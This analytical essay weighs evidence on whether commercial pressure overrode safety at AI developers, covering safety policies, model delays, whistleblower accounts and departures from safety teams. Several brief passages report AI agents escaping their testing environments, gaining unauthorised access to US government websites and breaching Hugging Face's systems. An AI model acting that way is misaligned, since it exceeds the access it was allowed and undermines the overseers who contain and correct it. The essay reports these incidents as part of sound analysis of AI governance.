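The death rates are less damning. *Polishing up the Pinto* (2005) gives the figures Schwartz collected. Each year the Pinto had 7.0 fatal accidents with fire per million cars on the road, compared with 7.3 for small cars and 6.8 for all cars. For deaths in rear-end fires, which were the critics' complaint, the Pinto's rate was 22% higher than that of comparable cars. Schwartz warned against relying on this comparison, partly because it included the Volkswagen Beetle, which had no fuel tank in the back. The regulator counted 27 deaths in rear-end crashes with fire up to mid-1977 and concluded the next year that the Pinto's fuel system was defective. Ford then recalled 1.5 million cars. The Pinto was defective and Ford did rush it, but the famous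 memo isn't evidence of either.

How much a leaked document proves depends on who wrote it, for whom, when, and which decision it could have affected. Suppose a spreadsheet leaks from an AI company that weighs the cost of another month of testing against the deaths a misused model might cause, putting a dollar value on each death. If the executives who cancelled the test had the spreadsheet in front of them that week, it is very strong evidence that commercial pressure overrode safety. If the company's policy staff prepared it as a comment on a bill, in the format legislators had asked for, it is much weaker evidence, because a careful company would probably have one too.

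OpenAI's mission statement has been received much like the Pinto memo. Ebrahim's reading of the missing word "safely" depends partly on timing, because the tax filing became public in November 2025, shortly after the restructuring. But OpenAI had already used the new wording that April, on the first page of its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), and in the next sentence it committed to "safely developing and deploying" its systems. Its public charter had described the mission in nearly the same words since 2018, so OpenAI may simply have updated the tax filing to match. A company that had decided to favor profit might well have wanted the change, but so might one whose lawyers were making its documents consistent, so the likelihood ratio is probably not much above 1.

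### When a company names its rivals

The best evidence of motive comes from the companies' own safety policies. If a developer states in a policy that it may relax a safeguard because of its competitors, outsiders don't have to infer that competition matters to it.

In April 2025, OpenAI announced in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) that it "may adjust" its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of this provision. OpenAI's argument rests on marginal risk, the risk that a release adds to what already exists. If a rival's model will help anyone build a weapon, OpenAI's refusal to help will stop fewer attackers.

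OpenAI set conditions for relaxing its safeguards. It must first rigorously confirm that the rival has released such a system, judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and announce the change publicly. Its safeguards must also stay more protective than the rival's, and it must share information to support this.

The argument works well if the two models are interchangeable, but less well if OpenAI's is more capable, cheaper or more widely used, because it could then help people who would have failed with the rival's. OpenAI itself judges whether the overall risk would rise. It presents the requirement to stay more protective than the rival as a guard against "a race to the bottom", but a developer could meet that requirement by being slightly more careful than the most careless company in the industry. If several developers adopted the same rule,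 one reckless release could allow all of them to relax their safeguards.

The clause is evidence that OpenAI's leaders expected rivals to affect which safeguards were worth keeping, but it only permits a change. Establishing the third premise, that the company dropped or weakened a safety measure, would require a case in which OpenAI used the clause. Such a case should be easier to find if OpenAI keeps its promise to announce any change.

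Anthropic went further in February 2026, when version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy dropped a pledge from the first version, from 2023. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company had promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. In explaining the change to TIME magazine, Semafor reports, an Anthropic executive said it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments" if competitors were "blazing ahead".

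Anthropic now separates the measures it will take regardless of its rivals from a stricter set that it recommends for the whole industry. It argues in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that the total risk depends on what all developers do, so if one paused while the others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". The company that paused would also lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic added that this situation had not yet arisen but looked likely enough to prepare for.

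In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) also gave other reasons: its tests were often inconclusive about whether a model had crossed a threshold, governments had been slow to act, and one company might be unable to build some of the stronger safeguards alone. As an example of such a safeguard, it cited the highest security standard in a report by the research organisation RAND, which the report described as "currently not possible". Anthropic wrote that it could have made compliance easy by defining the higher safety levels loosely, but that this would have undermined the policy's intent.

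Nobody knows whether one developer pausing alone would make the world less safe. Suppose the risk of a catastrophe is 10% if every developer carries on and 2% if they all pause. If a pause by one careful developer raises the risk to 11%, because it leaves the field to careless ones, that developer should carry on even if it has no interest in money. If the pause lowers the risk to 8%, because rivals feel less hurried or governments take notice, it should pause. Anthropic has to judge which case is closer to the truth while its revenue depends on the answer. Every other developer can also argue that pausing alone would raise the risk, and if they all accept that argument, the risk stays at 10% although each would prefer 2%.

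Anthropic's answer to this problem is a set of commitments under which it aims to follow the stricter recommendations when it can be confident that other relevant developers are doing the same. This makes the revision unusually good evidence for the subordination claim, because outsiders normally have to guess what a company would have done without the pressure, and here Anthropic has more or less told them. The other reasons it gave don't change this much, because the old policy required a pause if a safeguard proved impossible to build, and Anthropic's main argument against pausing is that its rivals would not pause.

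There is therefore good evidence for the first four premises for one measure, the pledge to pause. It remains unclear whether Anthropic revised the pledge to protect its revenue or because it sincerely thought that pausing alone would be dangerous, but rivals were an important part of the reason either way. People who agree that pausing alone would be dangerous can accept all this and still think the revision was right.

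Anthropic withdrew a promise about the future, its pledge to pause, but committed to maintain or improve its existing protections against the use of its models to make chemical or biological weapons. It also added public risk reports, with outside review in some circumstances. But a pledge to pause is mainly meant to bind a company when pausing would be expensive. Withdrawing it early removes that protection, even though nobody will notice a difference until that situation arises.

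### Delays and refusals

Companies also sometimes give up money for safety. This is evidence against the broadest charge, that growth always comes before safety, unless a less careful company would have done the same.

The Philadelphia Inquirer's *They said they would build AI safely. Then it went rogue* reports that OpenAI delayed a model called Astra in August 2026 over concerns that hackers could use it to overwhelm defenders. OpenAI later delayed another model, GPT-6.1 Astra. Its head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said the model had not met the company's safety standards, according to a second-hand account in 94.5 WPTI's *OpenAI Safety Worker Alleges Company's Culture Is Broken* (2026). Each delay gave rivals time to catch up or pull ahead.

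Outside pressure explains the August delay nearly as well as concern for safety does. OpenAI announced the delay within days of describing how its models had escaped from their testing environments. Around the same time, 15 Republican state attorneys general told the company that it may have broken the law, a senator demanded information about its security, and a congressman called for its chief executive to testify. Protesters gathered outside one of its offices. A company that cared only about revenue might well have waited too, because releasing a better hacking tool then could have brought lawsuits and new laws. If a company that puts safety first had a 90% chance of delaying, and a purely commercial one had a 60% chance, the delay would favor the safety explanation by a likelihood ratio of only 1.5.

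The second delay could be stronger evidence if OpenAI set the standard before testing the model, because a safety check would then have stopped a launch as intended. But OpenAI was still under scrutiny because its agents had by then gained unauthorised access to US government websites. A delay also costs much less than a cancellation, since the company can still sell the model later.

An act that looks cautious may not clearly improve safety. After disclosing its own breaches in July, Anthropic stopped testing its models on cybersecurity problems. That prevented more accidents of the same kind, but it also suspended a way of finding out how dangerous the models were.

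Anthropic lost the Pentagon's business in early 2026 because it refused to let the US military use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. The refusal is harder to attribute to outside pressure, because the strongest pressure, from the customer, was to agree. Anthropic may still have been protecting its reputation, since a developer that markets itself as the careful one might gain more from other customers and recruits than it loses on a defence contract. But it could not have been sure of that when it refused, so the refusal is better evidence of conviction than either of OpenAI's delays.

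However, the refusal is evidence about Anthropic's limits on what a customer could do with its models, which have little to do with how thoroughly it tests them before release. Anthropic also gave up its pledge to pause at around the same time. A company can keep one safeguard and drop another, so the refusal is a poor guide to what Anthropic would do if a rival were about to overtake it.

Reputation and conviction lead to different behaviour mainly when nobody outside is watching. An unannounced delay to a model in a quiet month, over a fault that no outsider knew about, would be far better evidence of OpenAI's priorities than either Astra delay. The public would probably hear about such a case only from someone who worked there.

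## What insiders' accounts can establish

Former employees can describe things that companies don't publish, such as how a manager responded to a request for more testing time. Their accounts are therefore often the best available evidence that a company dropped a safety measure, and that commercial pressure was the reason. But an honest insider may have seen only part of a decision, so a whistleblower (a current or former insider who discloses suspected wrongdoing or danger to a regulator, a court, the press or the public) can be mistaken despite being sincere and brave.

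### Seven criteria

How much even a true account can establish depends on how specific it is and whether the source has first-hand knowledge. In June 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told the New York Times that "some employees believed" Microsoft had released a new version of GPT-4 in its Bing search engine without proper testing. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* pointed out that this was his only specific complaint in the article and that Microsoft denied it. Kokotajlo was passing on what unnamed colleagues thought, which is much weaker evidence than if he had seen the test records himself. But his complaint named a product and a failure to test it properly, so documents could disprove it more easily than a general charge of recklessness.

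Records made at the time are valuable because people's memories change once they know how things turned out. After a well-known failure, a former employee may sincerely remember being more worried than they were, but hindsight can't affect an e-mail sent before the failure. The e-mails in which OpenAI staff reportedly worried about the monitoring of new models are therefore stronger evidence than the same people's recollections would be.

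Someone who gives up money or a career to speak probably believes what they are saying, but the sacrifice is much weaker evidence that they are right. An accusation is less informative when the person making it has a rival interest, such as a job with a competitor or a lawsuit, because they might have made it anyway. Insiders who defend a company have interests too. Josh Achiam, OpenAI's chief futurist, testified on the company's side in the Musk trial. When Musk's lawyer asked about his stake in OpenAI, he put it at more than $50 million, according to KTVU's *Live updates*.

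Independent corroboration is hard to find within one company, because people on the same team hear the same stories and often leave at around the same time. Two of them may agree only because they have discussed the matter with each other.

Cross-examination is questioning by an opponent who wants to find mistakes, can insist on an answer, and has often read the company's documents. The witness risks prosecution for lying under oath. Achiam would probably not have mentioned $50 million in a blog post.

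### Four accounts compared

The table applies these criteria to four critics. Jan Leike posted his criticism on X when he left OpenAI. Rosie Campbell testified at the Musk trial about her years at OpenAI. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic with a warning about the whole industry. David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, explained in an Atlantic essay why he had quit.

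| | Leike, May 2024 | Campbell, May 2026 | Coxon, September 2026 | Robinson, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-hand access | His team's resources and his arguments with leaders | Long-term safety work, 2021 to 2024 | Research at two developers, but not the future risk he warned about | Safety reports for 12 launches |
| Specificity | Low | Medium: particular teams and one release | Low on company decisions | Medium: workload and staffing |
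| Records made at the time | OpenAI's computing logs, which are not public | Her farewell message of 2024 | Of little use for testing a forecast | The safety reports themselves |
| Cost to the speaker | His job, and possibly his shares | Small, since she had already left | His job | His job |
| Rival interests | Joined Anthropic the same month | Musk, who owns a competitor, called her as a witness | Campaigns for new rules | Hired a publicity firm |
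| Independent corroboration | Partial, from anonymous sources | Partial, from other witnesses | Similar forecasts by others | Strong for the failures, weak for the hurry |
| Cross-examination | No | Yes | Only a public hearing | No |

Leike's posts are good evidence about the resources his own team received. As its head, he would have known when it couldn't get computing power. Fortune later reported, citing people familiar with the team, that it had never received the 20% that OpenAI promised. This supports the third premise, that the company dropped or weakened a safety measure, if research on controlling future systems counts as a safety measure. Fortune's sources may not be independent of Leike, since they could have been his close colleagues. Leike offered little support for the fourth premise, that commercial pressure was the reason, beyond the words "shiny products". The long dispute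 over priorities that he described would have looked much the same if OpenAI's leaders had sincerely thought the problem was easier than he did.

Altman agreed with Leike that OpenAI had a lot more to do and said the company was committed to doing it. He did not address the complaint about computing power. Almost any chief executive would respond similarly to a respected colleague, so the reply hardly changes the probability that commercial pressure overrode safety.

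A better reason for doubt is that Ilya Sutskever, who led the team with Leike and announced his own departure a couple of days earlier, had nearly the same access but apparently reached the opposite conclusion. Goldman and Kahn quote him as "confident that OpenAI will build AGI that is both safe and beneficial". (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do almost any intellectual task a person can.) But polite farewells are common, and OpenAI's exit terms at the time discouraged criticism, so Sutskever's statement deserves less weight than Leike's. Leike's move to Anthropic is hard to interpret. Anthropic benefits when people think OpenAI is careless, but someone who left OpenAI because he couldn't do his safety research there would naturally look for a company where he could.

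Campbell is the only one of the four whom an opposing lawyer questioned. Her team prepared for the risks of very advanced AI. She testified that OpenAI told her at the end of 2024 that it would dissolve the team, and that she saw no other job there in which she could continue the work (Piedmont Exedra). About half of the team left OpenAI rather than take another job there, according to Business Insider's *Sam Altman had a bad day in court*. Her account of the team's dissolution and of a company turning from research to products is first-hand evidence for the second premise, that leaders changed their plans or budgets, but weaker evidence about why they did so. Her main contribution to the third premise is her description of a release in India.

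Campbell's testimony is consistent with her farewell message of late 2024. She wrote then that some of the changes of the previous year had unsettled her, so she did not invent her unease for the trial.

On cross-examination, a lawyer asked Campbell whether she understood that developing AI took massive amounts of computing power, such as OpenAI got through its deals with Microsoft. She agreed that commercial products needed it but said that it was "not necessarily needed to achieve the mission". The lawyer's argument is serious. If OpenAI can't pursue its mission without that much computing power, it has to earn or raise a great deal of money, and a turn towards products is not by itself a betrayal. But needing investors' money is a form of commercial pressure, so the argument explains where the pressure came from and leaves open whether it led OpenAI to give up any safety. Whether the mission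 needs that much computing power is a question about research strategy, and Campbell's years at OpenAI don't make her the final authority on it.

Campbell, whom Musk's lawyers had called as a witness, said that xAI probably had a worse approach to safety than OpenAI. This was awkward for Musk, and a witness who only wanted to help his side would have avoided saying it, so it makes her criticism of OpenAI more believable. It also suggests that she was not claiming OpenAI was unusually careless.

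According to SecurityWeek, the judge had told the lawyers to keep to Musk's claims. Neither side therefore had much reason to examine in detail whether OpenAI's tests were good enough. The jury also did not have to decide whether Campbell was right, because the verdict form put the timing of Musk's lawsuit first, as LawFuel's *The OpenAI Defense* explains. OpenAI responded with its own witnesses, including the director Zico Kolter, who testified that in his experience the company had not put profit ahead of safety. Kolter joined the board in August 2024, a few months before Campbell left, so the two were mostly describing different periods.

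Coxon's warning is the least useful of the four for deciding whether commercial pressure overrode safety, though it was probably the most alarming. He accused the companies of "gambling with our lives" (Bot Mutiny, *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'*, 2026). In October 2026, he and other former insiders told the New York City Council that people might lose control of AI (Gioino, *It’s ‘more likely than not’ humanity loses control*, 2026). He also proposed rules for the city (IBTimes UK, *Former Anthropic Researcher Warns AI Could Escape Human Control*, 2026).

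Coxon worked at two developers, so he could compare how they operate. But his central claim is a forecast about the future, which nobody can observe first-hand. The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026) compares his forecast to that of Geoffrey Irving, a former OpenAI employee who puts the chance that smarter-than-human AI will drive humanity extinct at around 50%. Irving's agreement does not corroborate anything about Anthropic, because two people who have read the same research can make the same forecast without either having seen a manager cancel a test.

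Coxon accuses the developers of falling short of what a careful firm would do. That could be true even if neither OpenAI nor Anthropic had ever given up a safety measure. The word "gambling" suggests that the companies carry on because they have something to gain. This bears on the first premise, that pressure existed, but establishing that premise hardly requires an insider's account.

At the council hearing, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta could not say how big the risk is. The most informative response from inside Anthropic was an unofficial one from Evan Hubinger, who leads its alignment science. According to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #81* (2026), he put the risk of extinction above 10% within a decade but considered current models low-risk. His response suggests that Coxon's resignation need not reflect secret knowledge, because Hubinger shares much of Coxon's fear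 and chose to stay.

Robinson's essay addresses more of the six premises than the other three accounts do. He spent three and a half years at OpenAI, helped to draft the Preparedness Framework and oversaw the safety reports for 12 launches, according to *OpenAI safety employee quits, says 'time for trial and error is over'* (2026), a Reuters story published by Tuoi Tre News. He described a company that "sprints from one launch to the next" and staff so busy that they seldom had the chance to consider big changes. This is first-hand support for the first two premises. He also addressed the fifth, that a product failed as a result. He argued that OpenAI's habit of releasing systems, looking for problems and then improving the safeguards "guarantees periodic failures". He gave the example of OpenAI's agents breaching the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

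His account is weaker on the two premises in between. A complaint that the whole company takes too little care doesn't identify a particular safeguard that it dropped. One of his most concrete observations is that he never met a colleague with experience of making aircraft fly safely or preventing nuclear meltdowns. OpenAI could check this against its personnel files. If it is true, the company may well have been badly prepared, but never having had that expertise is different from giving it up. OpenAI's leaders may also sincerely believe that learning from releases, which the company calls "iterative deployment", is the safest way to develop AI. Robinson's call for "stronger incentives for safety" from outside the company implies that the existing incentives work against safety, though that is his interpretation and not something he observed.

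Parts of the essay are credible because they reflect badly on Robinson, and people seldom invent reasons why their own work fell short. But he wrote it after the breaches had become public, when anyone responsible for OpenAI's safety reports might have wanted to blame the schedule. The reports offer a partial check. If those for the most hurried launches mention that time was short, they support him. If they express confidence that he now says he lacked, either he changed his mind afterwards or OpenAI's safety reports are less candid than they look. Robinson disclosed that he had hired a publicity firm and wrote that the decision to speak out was his alone. Such a firm probably affects an essay's readership more than its accuracy.

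OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the company pauses training or holds back models when it needs to slow down. He added that it was making "significant changes" to the security of its testing environments and improving its monitoring. The News International reported that OpenAI had just cancelled the release of a model and stopped training its most advanced ones. These actions support Pusateri's answer, but they date from the weeks around Robinson's departure, while Robinson's complaint covers several years. Pusateri also did not answer the claim about overworked staff. His promise of better monitoring slightly supports Robinson, since it suggests that the earlier monitoring was not good enough.

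### Who speaks and who stays silent

Insiders who speak publicly are not a representative sample. In the week of Leike's resignation, Vox revealed that OpenAI had required departing employees to sign agreements never to criticise it. Those who refused could lose their vested equity, the shares they had already earned, which often made up most of their pay. The practice went back to at least 2019 and came to light because Kokotajlo refused to sign and told Vox about it.

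Altman said that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested shares, and the company began removing the terms. But such a threat can deter people even if no one carries it out. An employee deciding whether to publish a critical essay in 2023 could not have known that OpenAI would not take back their shares.

In June 2024, eleven current and former OpenAI employees and two people from Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They wrote that confidentiality agreements kept them from voicing concerns about the risks of AI. They asked companies to stop enforcing agreements that forbid risk-related criticism, and to let staff raise concerns anonymously with the board, regulators and an independent organisation. OpenAI responded that it was proud of its safety record and considered rigorous debate crucial. It also set up an anonymous hotline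 for employees.

Platformer complained that people who sign such letters fail to connect their worries to the decisions their companies make. That is a fair description of the evidence, but the missing detail shouldn't count against the signatories. If their confidentiality agreements barred them from describing a cancelled test, their letter would be vague whether or not they had seen one. The letter still lacks those facts, so a reader who was unsure about OpenAI before reading it should remain fairly unsure afterwards.

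Fear can keep employees quiet, as can money and contracts. CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026) reports that the three safety researchers whom OpenAI dismissed in autumn 2026 wrote of fear among their former colleagues, while OpenAI defended the dismissals as a response to an alleged breach of trust. Employees who are unsure which side is right may still decide that speaking is too dangerous.

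Selection also skews insiders' accounts against the companies. People who worry about AI are the most likely to apply for jobs on safety teams, and the most worried of them are the most likely to resign in public. Campbell testified that OpenAI's mission to benefit humanity had attracted her to the company. Someone who joins for that reason will notice neglect sooner than a product engineer would, but will also be quicker to mistake an ordinary trade-off for neglect. A developer that hires many such people will produce more public critics than one that hires none, even if it is the safer of the two.

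A rough calculation shows how much both kinds of selection matter. Kolter testified that about 200 people work on safety at OpenAI. If each member of a team that size had a 1% chance per year of publicly accusing a careful company of neglecting safety, and a 3% chance at a careless one, the careful company would still face at least one accusation in 87% of years, compared with almost 100% for the careless one. Having at least one accuser in a year is therefore weak evidence of carelessness, since it is only about 1.15 times as likely at the careless company. Exactly six accusers in one year would be about 14 times as likely there, but only if they decided independently, and colleagues who resign often encourage one another.

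On the same figures, exit agreements make silence much weaker evidence that a company is careful. Without the agreements, a year with no accusations would be about 59 times as likely at the careful company as at the other, so silence would be excellent evidence in its favor. If agreements stop nine out of ten would-be critics at both companies, a silent year is only 1.5 times as likely at the careful one. OpenAI's exit terms therefore made it harder for the company to benefit from its employees' silence, even in years when it may have been careful.

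Support from employees is just as hard to interpret. After the board dismissed Altman in November 2023, the vast majority of the staff signed a letter threatening to quit unless he returned. Platformer noted that their shares would be worth millions of dollars if OpenAI's business kept growing. Campbell also signed, but her signature did not express confidence in Altman's approach to safety. She told the jury she signed because she feared that OpenAI would otherwise fall apart and its employees would end up at Microsoft, which she thought would care even less about safety.

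### How often employees turn out to be right

Other industries offer some guidance on how far to trust an employee who reports a problem. NAVEX, which runs reporting hotlines for thousands of employers, publishes yearly benchmarks of how often investigations confirm employees' reports. In recent years the median employer has substantiated roughly 45% of the reports it could investigate. Investigations confirm reports from people who give their names somewhat more often than anonymous ones.

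The share of reports that were substantiated is high enough to rule out the assumption that people who complain are mostly acting on a grudge. The remaining reports include honest mistakes and true reports that nobody could prove. Employers generally investigate the reports themselves or pay someone else to, which may lower the rate. The rate also leaves out employees who saw misconduct and didn't report it.

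Above all, most of these reports concern matters such as harassment, discrimination or a colleague's expenses. It is much easier to establish whether a manager falsified an invoice than whether a company takes catastrophic risk seriously. The benchmark may be a reasonable starting point for judging a claim that someone skipped a particular test, which records could confirm or refute, but it is close to useless for judging Leike's sentence about safety culture.

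The number of reports can also mislead. *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems* (Stubben and Welch, 2020) examined NAVEX's records for more than a thousand listed American companies. Companies whose employees made more internal reports later had fewer lawsuits and paid less in fines and settlements. This is probably because employees use a hotline when they trust it, and managers who hear about problems early can fix them. The study can't prove this, because well-run companies may have both better hotlines and fewer lawsuits.

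If the same holds for AI developers, a long list of internal safety complaints is not a bad sign in itself, and outsiders should worry more about a developer with none. Public accusations are different because employees often go to the press only after trying internal channels, so an essay in The Atlantic may indicate that those channels failed. It would be useful to know how many concerns OpenAI's hotline has received since 2024 and how many the company acted on.

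### California's threshold

In June 2025, experts advising California's governor at his request recommended protecting whistleblowers at AI companies. Their report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), argued that such protections can help the public learn more than developers choose to disclose. That September the state adopted SB 53, a law on the most capable AI models, which took effect in January 2026.

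SB 53 protects employees of these models' developers whose job is to assess or manage the risk of serious safety incidents. A developer may not punish them for reporting a danger or a violation of the law, or use a contract to stop them from reporting. The employee needs "reasonable cause to believe" that the developer has violated SB 53, or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk is, roughly, one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Employees can report to the state attorney general, a federal authority, or someone inside the company with the power to investigate.

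Reasonable cause is deliberately a fairly low threshold. An employee would probably meet it if they found that a test for biological weapons had disappeared from the schedule a week before launch, and that a manager had written "no time for this". If an outside laboratory had already run the test, the employee was wrong, but the law still protects the report. A higher threshold, such as proof, would silence people who have seen one alarming document and can't get access to the rest, and they are often the only people who can alert an investigator.

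Legal protection therefore does not show that a report is true. When a journalist attributes an accusation to "a protected whistleblower," readers learn that the accusation may have been reasonable, not that anyone has confirmed it. It is also a mistake to assume that an unprotected report is false. An accurate report that a company cut a test of how its chatbot responds to suicidal users might fall outside the catastrophic-risk provision, because each incident harms one person. Robinson's complaint about a company in constant haste may be too general to count as a specific danger, and in any case SB 53 does not list magazines among the places to report one.

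A court that rules for a whistleblower may not settle the underlying accusation either. A former xAI engineer has sued the company, alleging that it fired him for repeatedly warning about safety, discriminatory bias and other risks of its chatbot Grok (Law360's *Former XAI Engineer Says He Was Fired Over Safety Warnings*). If he wins, the court will have found that xAI punished him for speaking, but it could do so without deciding whether Grok was unsafe or whether xAI had ignored his warnings to save money. The lawsuit may still help answer those questions, because the engineer's lawyers can demand xAI's internal messages and question its managers under oath.

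## Departures and disbanded teams

Departures are evidence even if the people who leave don't explain why. An outsider can count them, compare the number with ordinary turnover and find out what happened to the work. A count doesn't depend on anyone's memory or honesty, but it also doesn't show why people left. People who cite the departures from OpenAI usually supply their own explanation.

### The teams OpenAI closed

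OpenAI announced its Superalignment team in July 2023, under Sutskever and Leike, to work out how to control AI systems much smarter than people. On 17 May 2024, days after Sutskever's departure became public, Goldman and Kahn relayed a Bloomberg report that OpenAI had dissolved the team and would fold it into its broader research. Kahn (2024) reported in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* that about 25 people were still on the team and that OpenAI told them it was reassigning them within the company. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, replied to Leike that the company needed "harmony of safety and capabilities". They emphasized testing models under development much more than theories about how to make future ones safe.

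The AGI Readiness team, where Campbell worked, closed in October 2024. Its leader, Miles Brundage, resigned and said that its staff were being "distributed among other teams", as Fortune (2024) reported. (Piedmont Exedra's account of Campbell's testimony has Superalignment closing in late 2024 too, which is about half a year too late.)

OpenAI's explanation is that it spread the safety work across the company. Mark Chen, its chief research officer, made a similar case for embedding safety in research when the head of safety left in 2026, according to The Next Web. This can help, because a researcher who sits with the engineers building a model can get a fault fixed, while a separate team may only be able to report it. But a researcher inside a product group may have to drop a long project whenever a launch needs more staff, and without a separate budget for the team, it is much harder to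 tell whether its work has shrunk.

However, OpenAI hasn't moved steadily towards integration. The Next Web reports that in February 2026 OpenAI disbanded its Mission Alignment team, Superalignment's successor, after 16 months. OpenAI must therefore have set up this new separate team at about the time it was dispersing AGI Readiness. That looks more like frequent reorganisation than a plan.

OpenAI denied that it disbanded its Preparedness team in summer 2026, but the dispute is partly over the word "disbanded". The company said that research leaders for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for AI self-improvement all reported to its head of safety. The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) points out that the Financial Times had reported much the same arrangement, with senior staff in existing teams taking over these areas. Engadget's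 *OpenAI denies disbanding its preparedness team* (2026) adds a more useful detail, that OpenAI described staff cuts as "streamlining" before its stock-market listing, after Altman had asked employees to concentrate on ChatGPT. If that is right, it supports the second premise, that leaders responded to commercial pressure, but it does not show whether OpenAI tests models less thoroughly under the new arrangement.

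### How many people left

The best-known figure comes from Kokotajlo, who estimated in August 2024 that about 16 of the roughly 30 people who had worked on AGI safety at OpenAI remained (Goldman 2024, *Exodus at OpenAI*). That is about 14 departures, or 47%. Other coverage soon altered the claim, with Obsolete's *End of an Era* changing "nearly half" to more than half and Tech.co's *Half of OpenAI’s Safety Team Quit as Concerns Over AGI Mount* saying that all 14 had left the Superalignment team.

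Public reports make the number of departures believable. Goldman names eight people who left after Sutskever and Leike. Those eight, Sutskever, Leike, Kokotajlo, William Saunders, and two researchers whom OpenAI reportedly fired over alleged leaks, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, make exactly 14, although Kokotajlo may have had a slightly different list in mind. The starting figure of 30 is harder to believe. If Superalignment alone still had about 25 members in May, after several of these people had left, a starting total of 30 would mean the company had almost no safety staff outside that team. OpenAI's reply to Goldman neither confirmed nor disputed the numbers.

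Whether 14 departures is a lot depends on how many people would have left anyway. Suppose ordinary turnover at an AI developer is about 15% a year, though the true rate could easily be higher because rivals compete so hard for staff. At 15%, each person would have about a 10% chance of leaving in the eight months from January to August, so we would expect about 3 of the 30 to leave through ordinary turnover.

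If people decide independently, the binomial formula gives the chance of exactly k departures:

(number of ways to choose k people out of 30) × 0.1^k × 0.9^(30 − k)

Adding this up for every k from 14 to 30 gives about 0.0000003, or 1 in 3.3 million. The result changes a great deal with the assumptions:

| Assumption | Expected departures | Chance of 14 or more |
|---|---|---|
| 30 staff, each with a 10% chance of leaving | 3 | 1 in 3.3 million |
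| 45 staff, each with a 10% chance | 4.5 | 1 in 12,000 |
| 30 staff, each with a 20% chance | 6 | 1 in 1,100 |
| 30 staff, each with a 30% chance | 9 | 1 in 25 |
| 30 staff in six groups of five, each group with a 10% chance of leaving together | 3 | 1 in 63 |

The last row matters most because colleagues follow each other out, even though average turnover is the same as in the first row. Kokotajlo said that the departures were not coordinated and that people were "individually giving up". That rules out a pact, but people who never discuss leaving can still react to the same event, such as their manager's resignation or the closure of their team. A chance of 1 in 63 is also less impressive because nobody calculates the odds for the many teams that lost few people. Among 63 similar groups, we would expect about one to lose this many people by chance.

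Even so, chance is a poor explanation, because the extreme version of clustering is unlikely and 14 departures would be very surprising under most of the other assumptions. Something probably happened at OpenAI in 2024 that made safety researchers leave.

But the calculation is evidence only against ordinary turnover, and it supports every other explanation, including several that have nothing to do with giving up safety. Suppose this many departures had a 30% chance of happening if commercial pressure was overriding safety, and a 20% chance if the researchers were merely on the losing side of the fight over Altman's dismissal. The departures would favor the first explanation over the second by a likelihood ratio of only 1.5. That ratio would be the same whether the odds against so many people leaving through ordinary turnover were a thousand to one or a billion to one.

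### Other reasons to leave

Five rival explanations are plausible for the departures of 2024, and more than one of them is probably true. They lead to somewhat different expectations:

| Explanation | Who should leave | When | What should happen to the work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial pressure overrode safety | Safety staff more than other researchers | After refused requests or rushed launches | It shrinks or stops |
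| Better offers | Anyone rivals want to hire, at every developer | When rivals are recruiting | New hires continue it |
| New rival firms | Colleagues of the founders, from any team | Soon after a founder leaves | New hires continue it |
| Aftermath of the board crisis | People close to the losing side | In the months after November 2023 | It suffers if it depended on them |
| Reorganisation | Members of the closed teams | After the closure | It moves with those who stay |
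| Personal conflict | People who worked closely with one leader | After a quarrel | It resumes under someone else |

Each rival explanation has some evidence. Sutskever said he was leaving for a project that was personally meaningful to him. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, left in 2024 and started her own AI company. Kokotajlo said the outcome of the board crisis "sealed the deal" for him, though he had already been thinking of leaving. Altman's own explanation was that his "vibes" don't really fit with much of traditional AI safety (quoted in The Decoder's *OpenAI's safety brain drain finally gets an explanation*). This could describe a clash of personalities or a difference in priorities.

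Comparing departures among safety staff with those on other teams would help most, and that evidence is mixed. OpenAI has lost many people who didn't work on safety. In April 2026 its product chief, the head of its video generator Sora and a chief technology officer for business products all left on the same day, according to The Next Web. *“Code Red” memo triggers strategic reorganization at OpenAI* (Gülen, 2026) cites a Financial Times report that senior staff had left as the company moved resources from long-term research to ChatGPT. One was Jerry Tworek, who had led work on an important reasoning model and said he wanted to try research that was "hard to do at OpenAI".

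Tworek's case suggests an explanation between the two extremes. Commercial pressure may have reduced support for all research that wouldn't soon improve a product, including long-term safety research. Safety would still have been subordinated to commercial goals if OpenAI would otherwise have kept the safety work. But the company's leaders would have been impatient with long projects in general, with no particular wish to get rid of safety researchers.

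These departures mostly date from 2026, and a few executives are not a comparison group for 30 researchers in 2024. We would need to know what share of OpenAI's other researchers left between January and August 2024. If it was 15%, safety staff left at three times that rate, but if it was 40%, their rate was only slightly higher. Company growth can't substitute for this figure. Obsolete writes that OpenAI's staff were "mostly different" a year after the board crisis, but headcount had grown from about 770 to 1,700, so most staff would have been new even if nobody had left.

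Comparing OpenAI with other developers would test the explanation that researchers left for better offers. If Google DeepMind lost a similar share of its safety researchers in the same months, the job market is the likely cause. If Anthropic lost hardly any, something about OpenAI probably drove people away, or something about Anthropic attracted them. Not all the moves were from OpenAI to Anthropic. Tomek Korbak, one of the three researchers OpenAI dismissed in 2026, had worked at Anthropic first.

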